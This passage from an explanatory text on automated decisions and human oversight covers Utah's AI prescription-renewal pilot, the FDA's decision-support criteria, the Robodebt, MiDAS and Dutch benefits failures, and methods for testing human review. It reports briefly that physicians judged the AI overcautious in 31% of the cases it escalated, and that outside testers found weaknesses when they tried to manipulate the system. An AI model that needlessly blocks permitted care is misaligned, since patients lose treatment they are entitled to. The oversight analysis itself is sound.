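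The chatbot checks which drugs pharmacies have dispensed to the patient and asks medical questions. It can then renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a treatment. The programme covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

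In the first of three phases, a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Accounts differ on when this phase ends. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* mentions the first 250 patients. The second rule would be far weaker, because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug. Even 250 renewals in one class with no serious error would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of serious errors is below about 1.2%.

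As evidence at launch, the company reported that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Planning urgent care treatment is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI escalated the other 28%, and the physicians thought it had been overcautious in 31% of them, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. At these rates, out of 1,000 requests, the AI would have renewed about 65 prescriptions against the physician's judgement and escalated about 87 unnecessarily.

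The reviewers' agreement or disagreement with the AI doesn't prove whether the AI was right. They were Doctronic's own physicians, and they were judging recommendations the AI had already made, a situation in which the doctors in earlier trials often missed mistakes. The sample was also small, and the state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the programme, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that after about three months nobody had notified the state of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements as ranging from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses.

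Doctors have objected to the way the state set up the programme as well as to its risks. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that 11 of the board's members asked the state to halt the programme, citing side effects and drug interactions. Five AI specialists oversee the programme, none of them a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it would involve the medical board more. In July 2026 physicians were still reviewing every renewal, but Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon.

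The biggest weakness may be the information the AI receives. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but not whether a doctor has since told the patient to stop taking one or whether the patient's kidneys are failing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts that such gaps matter most in long-term care, which is what the programme covers. But it decided not to require the full medical record, and instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share it or to have a free video appointment.

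The office gave several reasons. The drug list already leaves out the riskiest drugs. Pharmacists in most states can extend a prescription with no more information than the AI has, and busy clinics often approve renewals without looking closely at recent tests. The office also noted that a physician checks every renewal in the first phase, but that reason no longer applies once the phase ends.

The same memo gives reason to doubt that the list is narrow enough. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and requiring recent laboratory results for some blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. All of these drugs were on the list, even though it was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine tests. For the blood thinners, the office also wants the AI to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations. A "yes" to any of these questions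 would send the case to a physician.

Doctronic's terms of service also said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wants neither protection to apply to prescription renewals. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician.

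### The cost of withholding autonomy

Requiring a clinician's approval can also harm patients, because some will wait too long or never see a clinician. These patients don't appear in an error log, so a team that counts only the AI's mistakes will overestimate how safe human review is.

Eye screening provides the clearest measurements. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with 164 people aged 8 to 21 who had diabetes. Half could have the autonomous eye test during an ordinary clinic visit, and all of them completed it. The clinic referred the other half to an eye specialist in the usual way, and only 22% had an examination within six months. Of the patients in whom the AI found a problem, 64% then saw a specialist. Abràmoff also took part in this trial, so it isn't independent of the company.

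Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with diabetes, 100 of whom have serious eye disease. If it refers everyone and 22% go, specialists see 220 people and find about 22 of the 100 cases, even if they never miss one. If the clinic uses the autonomous test instead, the test detects 87 of the cases and wrongly refers about 84 healthy people. With 64% of those referrals completed, specialists see only about 110 people but find about 56 cases. (This combines accuracy measured in adults with attendance measured in young people, so the real numbers would differ.)

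More generally, an autonomous test that reaches everyone and detects a share s of cases will find more disease than a specialist who detects a share t but reaches only a share a of patients when

s > a × t

Even a perfect specialist would need to see more than 87% of patients to find more cases than a test that detects 87% of them. This comparison leaves out false alarms and differences in how much harm each kind of miss does. A team can account for both with the harm formula from earlier.

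Utah's case for its programme has the same structure but much weaker evidence. In its memo, the state cites an estimate that 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. It adds that about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and that a new patient can wait weeks or months for an appointment. But people also stop taking medicines because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, and faster renewals would not help with most of these problems. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

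The value of autonomy also depends on what patients would otherwise get. Swedish women already had two radiologists reading their mammograms, so an AI that replaced both would have needed to meet a very high standard, and the MASAI researchers kept one radiologist. The saved reading time could still help other patients. AJMC quotes the trial's lead author, Jessie Gommers, as saying this might shorten waiting times.

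### How the FDA separates support from a device

In the United States, a system's regulatory status depends partly on whether it leaves the decision to a clinician. A law from 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency revised in January 2026, explains how it interprets the exemption. To qualify, software has to meet all four of these conditions:

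1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or sensor, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

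Under the first condition, software that analyses images is a device however well it explains its answers, so the mammogram, chest X-ray and eye systems are all devices. Whether software that works from written records is a device often depends on the fourth condition.

One of the FDA's examples shows how hard that condition can be to meet. A program reads a patient's record, including the radiologist's report on a mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, the decision isn't urgent, and the clinician has the time and training to assess the studies behind the program. The FDA still classes it as a device because the clinician can't tell what information it used, whether the training data resembled their own patients, or which factors led to the recommendation.

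The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software, and by having the output mention relevant information that is missing or unexpected. The second recommendation would help with errors like the one in the insurance example, where the clinician never learns that a letter exists. Decision2Care logs the evidence behind each answer, which also lets people review the basis for a diagnosis.

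Software for urgent decisions automatically fails the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to examine its reasoning. The FDA cites automation bias as one reason. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from established factors can avoid regulation, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours can't. The agency also counts alarms for life-threatening conditions as devices, so a tool like AI Consult would probably need FDA oversight in the United States for at least some of its red alerts.

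In 2022 the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options. In its revised guidance, the agency says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate" and that the guidance doesn't directly address AI, including chatbots for clinicians and AI-generated prescription renewals.

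The test requires only that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, even if they rarely do. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can understand that basis, but it sets no minimum share of errors that users must catch. Software could meet all four conditions even if most of its users approved whatever it recommended. It could then reach patients without the FDA seeing any evidence of its accuracy, whereas LumineticsCore had to complete a trial first. An autonomous system may therefore have stronger evidence behind it than an advisory one.

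Utah's programme doesn't fit this scheme neatly. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, and Doctronic's chatbot deals with patients directly. Once physicians stop reviewing each renewal, it will be hard to say the system supports a professional. But the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

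### Support or a finished conclusion

Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that "decision support" is usually the wrong name for clinical AI tools. Most of these tools, they write, present a finished conclusion that competes with the doctor's judgement, and any support they offer is mainly an explanation justifying that conclusion. If that is right, many decisions that officially belong to a clinician are closer to decisions the AI makes on its own.

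They argue first that most diagnostic errors don't come from a lack of medical knowledge. Two common causes are that doctors stick to a first impression despite later evidence, and that they settle on an answer before considering all the evidence. A machine that supplies an answer at the start can encourage both.

The paper's main example is sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body injures itself while responding to an infection. Two patients may have identical readings at one moment, although one is recovering and may be ready to go home while the other is getting worse and may soon need intensive care. A tool that predicts from that moment alone will treat them the same. Sokol and colleagues want tools that help doctors follow how a patient's condition is changing and reason about what is still uncertain.

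AI Consult partly addresses this criticism. It comments only after clinicians have entered their own diagnosis or treatment, so they must think about the case first. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the model's first response to any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the software flagged them. Some may have learned to write notes that avoided red responses, but the independent physicians also found fewer errors.

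A different reply is that not every medical decision needs a clinician's reasoning. Sokol and colleagues themselves count the detection of diabetic eye disease among AI's successes, and note that such tasks are self-contained. A developer can openly assign that decision to the software and test it as an autonomous system. Doctors still disagree about how to define sepsis, however, so even a good test set would contain disputed answers. An AI system that gave only a verdict on sepsis would be hard to validate and hard for a clinician to challenge, whereas one that showed the last 12 hours of readings and which results were still missing would give the clinician information to reason with.

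## Public benefits, insurance and credit

Medical AI systems usually go through some kind of trial before doctors rely on them. Governments have automated decisions about benefits with much less testing, and some of the mistakes have harmed tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Australia billed welfare recipients for false debts under its Robodebt scheme, Michigan wrongly accused unemployed people of fraud through its MiDAS system, and the Dutch tax authority treated parents who had made mistakes on a form as fraudsters.

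| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software decided | Whether someone owed a debt, and how much | Whether a claimant had committed fraud | Which applications officials should check |
| Missing check | An officer who examined the file and contacted the recipient | An examiner who reviewed each finding | An individual assessment of each family |
| People affected | About 381,000 received refunds | About 40,000 | About 44,000 received compensation, a figure now in dispute |
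| Error rate | Unknown, but the method itself was unlawful | 93% of the fully automatic findings that the state reviewed | Unknown |
| Duration | July 2015 to November 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 | At least 2012 to 2019 |

### Robodebt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services compared the earnings recipients declared with the figures their employers gave the tax office. Where the gap was largest, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for pay records. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. The overview of the royal commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes what replaced these reviews.

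Robodebt sent recipients letters telling them to explain online why the income they had reported differed from their employer's figure. If they didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then raised a debt for any fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit they had received.

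Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half, earning nothing in those 13 fortnights. Averaging their income over the whole year assigns them A$1,000 in every fortnight, so 13 correct payments look like overpayments. The method works only for people with steady earnings, and many people claim benefits because their earnings aren't steady.

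From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of cases its officers had reviewed in a year. Some went to addresses that the recipients had left long before. The department deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters, to push people online. By late January 2017 the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

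Some recipients owed money, so nobody knows how many of the debts were wrong. But in late 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government refunded A$746 million and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Supplementary Submission Inquiry into Centrelink's compliance program* counts 470,000 debts based wholly or partly on averaging. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, a later settlement of A$475 million, which still needed a court's approval, would bring the total cost of repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion.

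One advantage of a coded rule is that people can read it before it runs. Government lawyers reviewed this one in 2014, before the system had raised any debts, and warned that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal to Cabinet left averaging out and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. In 2017 the Ombudsman examined the system's rules and concluded that they matched the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years. A law firm's draft advice in 2018 called the method unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version, and neither the firm nor the government lawyers had the power to stop the system.

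### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared unemployment claims with employers' wage records. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" because it followed fixed logic trees. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer arrived within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it recorded a finding of fraud. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even when the claimant said the mistake was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess.

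The system then demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpaid sum. If the claimant didn't pay, the state took their tax refunds and part of their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo didn't answer a questionnaire that she says she never saw. The state told her to repay $7,095 and added a penalty of $28,380.

Consultants had advised the agency to let MiDAS recommend a decision and have an examiner review it. Even that plan favoured agreeing with MiDAS, because an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. The agency instead let MiDAS issue many findings by itself, usually at night.

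Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in less than two years. The state first reviewed 22,427 fully automatic findings and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). It then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year.

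The gap between 93% and 47.5% doesn't show how much the staff helped, because the two groups contained different cases. A reversal also doesn't prove that a claimant was innocent, because the agency reversed findings based on averaging when the employer didn't supply weekly figures, which happened often. Data problems also added to the errors. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records suggesting that a faulty import left the system without information it needed.

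But the second figure does show that human review adds little when staff must follow the same rules as the software. Staff used the same logic trees, so they also treated a claimant's failure to respond as fraud. In August 2015 the agency switched off the automatic findings and gave the decisions to trained staff. A lawyer for some claimants told Metro Times that many of the abusive standards continued, with people applying them.

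Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified. In January 2024 a court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement covered only people whom the state had forced to pay without a chance to defend themselves.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

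In the Netherlands, officials made the final decisions on childcare benefits. From 2012 the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters for filling in a form incorrectly or paying too little of their share of childcare costs, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). The authority stopped their benefits without giving reasons and demanded thousands of euros back.

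*Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 Amnesty International report, describes a model that gave each application a risk score based partly on Dutch citizenship. Officials checked the applications with high scores but weren't told why the scores were high, and they could easily have taken a high score as evidence of fraud. However, NL Times reported that a witness told a parliamentary inquiry: "They were not automated decisions. Someone purposefully made that decision."

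The missing check was an individual assessment. According to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020), the finance ministry ran the benefit as a "mass process" and judges looked only at the rules. A parent who had paid slightly too little could lose the benefit for the whole year, and the highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. The officials were following a rule as rigid as any in MiDAS. The parliamentary inquiry blamed all three branches of government in its report, published in English by the Dutch House of Representatives (2024).

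The number of victims is uncertain. The Dutch government first expected several thousand, but it says about 69,500 parents had applied for compensation by the end of 2023 and about 44,000 received it. NL Times (2026) reports that a newspaper's unnamed sources said at least 20,000 of these parents were not victims and senior officials ignored warnings about this. In July 2026 the state secretary for finance told parliament that the reports had rightly raised questions (Dutch Ministry of Finance, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026).

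### One rule, many errors

Robodebt used no AI model, and the court describes the fraud findings in MiDAS as the work of logic trees. A designer who counted only decisions made by AI models would have counted none in either system. Counting kinds of automated decision would hardly have helped, since Robodebt mainly decided one thing, whether a person owed a debt, but did so hundreds of thousands of times. A decision inventory for such a system has to include the decisions that code makes and how often it makes them.

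A fixed rule also changes the pattern of errors. Suppose an agency has 100,000 cases to decide. A model that is wrong 5% of the time, independently in each case, will make about 5,000 mistakes. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the author of a coded rule has misunderstood the law. If so, the rule will be wrong for 60,000 people; otherwise it will be right for everyone. The rule produces 3,000 mistakes on average, so it looks safer by the harm formula, but an agency that chooses it accepts a one-in-20 chance of wrongly accusing 60,000 people. Models can fail in the same way, because every copy of a model may misread the same policy.

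The errors of a bad rule are at least easy to find. If 93% of findings are wrong, someone who properly investigates two of them at random has a better than 99% chance of finding a mistake. A rule's errors are also easier to undo than a model's scattered errors, which would have to be found one by one. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could reverse every debt that depended on it. The Australian department had a chance to check for errors before it expanded the scheme. It ran trials in 2015 and a limited release to about 1,000 people in July 2016, but didn't properly evaluate either before moving to 20,000 notices a week.

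Both agencies relied on the people they accused to correct the errors. This could not work well, because only about 40% of people in Robodebt's trials got in touch. The other 60% might have moved house, misunderstood the letter or given up, but the system treated their silence as an admission. That was also a decision, and probably the most harmful one in both systems.

In *Code and Consequences*, Gilman (2026) describes fraud-detection systems as "black boxes". Robodebt and MiDAS were also opaque to the people who received their notices, although the rules were simple enough to write on a page. Robodebt's notices gave no explanation of how the system had calculated the debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish their rules for independent experts to examine, explain automated decisions in plain language, and give people a clear way to seek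 a review. It also proposed a public body to audit such systems.

### How European law counts decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right applies whether a fixed rule or an AI model makes the decision. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result, and demand that a human intervene.

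Because of the word "solely", an organization could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the system produces. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this. Under their guidance, the employee's review counts as human involvement only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision and actually considers the relevant information.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how the score was calculated. The company gave her the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the details. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

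The court held that producing the score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to answer the woman's question, because the lender couldn't explain its decision and the company that could explain it claimed not to have made one. The court relied on the German judges' finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. By the same reasoning, a summary that almost always determines what a clinician approves, as in the invented knee-replacement example, could count as the decision.

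This is close to counting decisions by their effects, which is harder to evade than counting them by who signs the form. But the court didn't say how strong the influence has to be. A lender could count how often its staff depart from the score, but a low count may only mean that the score is usually right.

In February 2025 the same court ruled in another credit case, involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision, and that a complicated formula is not enough. American credit law also relies mainly on explanations. A lender there may refuse an application automatically, but has to give the specific main reasons, either with the refusal or when the applicant asks. The applicant can then recognise and correct a wrong reason, such as a debt they paid off years ago.

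### The AI Act and the United Kingdom

High-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act include those that assess people's creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance, or decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

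These duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on that list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt or the logic trees in MiDAS. Its definition of an AI system requires the ability to infer how to produce an output, and its introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. An agency that replaced a model with a less accurate coded rule could therefore escape the oversight duty, though the GDPR would still apply to the rule. The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch, so a developer might satisfy Article 14 by providing a clear display and a stop button, even if overseers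 never use the button.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rule when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened it. Organisations may now make most kinds of significant decision by automated means alone, without meeting one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. The Act also specifies that a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved.

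In effect, this moves the human check from before the decision to after it. That saves a lot of work when most decisions are right and people know how to complain. But if only 40% of people who receive a wrong decision respond, as in Robodebt's trials, and reviewers correct 60% of the cases they see, only 24% of the errors are corrected. Even then, the correction may come after the person has already missed a rent payment.

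### Health insurers

American health insurers often require approval before they will pay for a treatment. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the matter may make that decision, and they must consider the patient's circumstances. Insurers may still approve requests automatically. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. State laws like these generally don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves.

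In 2023, before California passed its law, ProPublica reported on a system at the insurer Cigna that compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of accepted tests and treatments. Claims that didn't match went to company doctors to be refused. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system used simple sorting technology, not AI, and was meant to speed up payment for routine tests. Patients have sued. California's requirement to consider individual circumstances would rule out a 1.2-second review, but a regulator would have to check the insurer's records to find such reviews.

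Another lawsuit is about whether an insurer's tool informed decisions or made them. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, which estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They claim the company used the estimates to end payment against the advice of patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead, partly because the company had promised in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide.

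The families also claim that patients won more than 90% of appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, 100,000 refusals would lead to about 200 appeals and about 180 or more reversals, and nobody would recheck the other 99,800 or so. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% is not an error rate for all the refusals. The insurer also can't take the lack of appeals as a sign that the rest were correct.

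In January 2026 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, including skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and a kind of knee surgery. Software can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can refuse payment. Doctors can resubmit a rejected request as often as they like, and Medicare may exempt doctors with a good record from the reviews.

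The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, adjusted for the quality of their work, so each refusal can increase a company's income. They also supply the clinicians who sign the refusals. Traditional Medicare rarely required advance approval before the pilot, so the pilot adds a decision instead of taking one over from a person. A doctor who doesn't want to argue may simply stop requesting the service, and that would look like a saving even if the patient needed it.

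### Approving automatically and refusing by hand

California and Medicare both let software approve a request on its own but require a person to deny one. Similarly, in Australia's old system for finding overpayments, software picked out suspicious files, but an officer had to establish the debt.

The reasoning follows from the harm formula, because a wrong refusal can leave one person without their home or treatment, while a wrong approval usually costs a large organisation a modest sum that it can sometimes recover.

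Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims, 900 of them valid. Software approves 880, of which 30 are invalid. That leaves 120 claims, 50 of them valid. If the software refused all 120, 50 people would wrongly be denied their benefit. If a clerk reviews them at £20 each, and approves 60% of the valid ones and none of the invalid ones, the office spends £2,400 and prevents 30 wrong refusals, at £80 per refusal prevented. A clerk who approves only 10% of the valid ones prevents five, at £480 each. The clerk sees only claims that the software has declined to approve, so the office has to make sure the clerk doesn't start to read "not approved" as "probably fraudulent".

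The design does nothing about the 30 invalid claims. If each costs £200, the office loses £6,000, which is more than it spends on the reviews. The loss can grow quickly once dishonest applicants learn what the software approves. The office can limit these losses by having staff check a random sample of approvals and all the largest payments.

Approving claims too easily can lose a lot of money. An audit found that Michigan paid more than $6 billion in unemployment benefits after March 2020 on claims it should have flagged for review, according to Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023), though the article doesn't say that software approved them. The Dutch government reports paying at least €30,000 to each recognised victim of the childcare benefits scandal. If 20,000 of those people were not victims, the mistaken payments came to at least €600 million. Paying quickly may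 still have been right for families who had already waited years, but such losses should be weighed against the benefits.

A backlog of possible refusals causes a different problem, because someone who never receives an answer is no better off than someone who is refused. This is presumably why California's law mentions delay. One remedy is to approve any application still undecided by a deadline. The US Education Department accepted such a deadline when it settled a lawsuit by students who said their colleges had deceived them. According to IBTimes UK's *450K Borrowers Win Debt Relief After Years of Limbo*, one group of more than 250,000 applications had to receive a decision by 28 January 2026. The department had decided only about 60,000 by then, so the rest, roughly 190,000, qualified for full relief without a decision on their claims. The department objected that this was unfair to taxpayers,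 and lost in court. No AI was involved, but an approve-only system with too few reviewers and a similar deadline would also approve applications that no one had decided.

Lending fits the design less well, because a wrong approval can hurt the applicant too. A borrower who can't repay may lose their savings and find it harder to borrow for years. Someone wrongly refused can try another lender, though this won't help if every lender uses the same score. A bank could let software approve small loans that the applicant can clearly afford, and have a person review refusals and any loans large enough to ruin the borrower.

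## Testing whether the change made the system safer

A bank that starts having a person decide the loan refusals its model proposes can't tell from the design alone whether it now makes fewer harmful mistakes, so it has to measure them before and after the change. It should compare the rate of unchecked errors, weighted by the harm each one does, including those made by whoever or whatever took over the model's decisions.

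Suppose the refund shop moves its policy decision into code and gives large payments to a clerk. Before the change, the model made 100 unchecked errors per 10,000 requests, costing £50 each on average, or £5,000 in total. Now the model makes 30 errors and the coded rule makes 40, all costing £50, while the clerk makes ten that cost £100 each. The model's errors have fallen by 70%, but the total cost has fallen by only 10%, to £4,500.

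A total can also hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic, so one month's total may depend on whether a single bad event happened that month. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average. A team should therefore report the worst kinds of error separately.

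The team testing the change should decide what counts as an error, and how heavily to weigh each kind, before it sees any results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that the decision to deploy an agent can change with which tasks are sampled and which judge is used.

### Replaying past cases

In the easiest test, the model, code and a person who can't see the original decisions each decide cases the system has already handled. The team then compares each set of answers with the correct ones.

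Finding the right answers is often the hardest part, because the records show only what somebody decided at the time. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a paper on AI for diagnosing disease from tissue samples, suggests using the consensus of several experts, more lab tests, or what later happened to the patient. A shop could have two experienced clerks decide each case separately and then discuss any they disagree on.

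Since every design handles the same cases, only the cases where the results differ help to choose between them. Suppose the model and a coded rule each decide 1,000 old requests. Only the rule is right on 12 of them, and only the model is right on three. If neither were better, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time. But if the model's 12 errors cost £50 each and the rule's three cost £500 each, the rule does more harm, £1,500 against £600.

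Comparing separate batches of cases from before and after the change takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, a team would need about 4,700 cases in each batch.

A system can pass a test without errors and still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a team would see no errors in 3,000 cases about 5% of the time, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So after 3,000 cases without an error, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. More generally, the upper limit after n cases without an error is about 3/n, so a claim of less than 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 error-free cases. If one error turns up, the team needs about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000 to support the same limit of 1 in 1,000. These figures assume that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the system will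 meet later, so a test on 3,000 simple refunds provides very little evidence about the error rate on complicated ones.

### Comparing a team with each of its members

When a person reviews a model's work, the results can be compared with those of the person alone and the model alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* that a human-AI team is worth keeping only if it does better than both.

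A reanalysis of two studies examined 8,723 judgements of chest X-rays or possible melanomas, made by clinicians with and without AI support in six settings. Each clinician or model gave a probability and scored 1 minus the squared error, so giving 0.8 to a disease that was present scored 0.96. In all six settings, clinicians with AI support scored higher than clinicians without it, by 0.002 to 0.084, but lower than the AI alone, by 0.014 to 0.033. A hospital that compared only clinicians with and without the AI would have kept them working together without learning that the AI did better by itself.

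Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Some clinicians also judged the same case more than once and may have remembered it. The score counts a missed melanoma and an equally confident false alarm as equally bad, so a hospital that weighted them by harm could reach a different conclusion. The opposite result is also possible. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, cited by Khosravi and Huo, the agent alone passed 0.67% of tasks, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%.

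When a team handles a case, nobody sees how either member would have done alone, and finding out means paying an expert to redo the case. Khosravi and Huo propose a way to choose which cases to redo on a limited budget. First, the team and each member separately do every case in a small pilot, and the results are used to train a program to predict how each member would do alone. Software then selects later cases at random to be redone and records the probability it gave each one. The probability is higher where the prediction is unreliable or the comparison is close, and lower where redoing the case is expensive. If one case costs four times as much to redo as another and everything else is equal, it is half as likely to be selected.

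The team then uses the replayed cases to correct the predictions. A case that had a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times, because it also represents cases the software did not select. This keeps the estimate right on average even when the predictions are poor. The team passes only if the lower 95% confidence limit is above zero for both comparisons.

In simulations where one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, this method recognised a better team 77.1% of the time, compared with 65.1% for a standard method on the same budget. When the two comparisons were equally hard, it did worse than the standard method, at 39.1% against 44.4%. A small company could use the random selection without the formula, which would still prevent staff from replaying only the cases they already find suspicious.

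### Planting known errors

Reviewers may read more carefully when they know they are being tested, so a team can measure what share of errors they normally catch by putting known errors into the ordinary queue. In the insurance example, the software would leave the physiotherapy letter out of a few summaries and record whether the clinician noticed. It would restore the letter before anything went to the insurer, whatever the clinician had decided.

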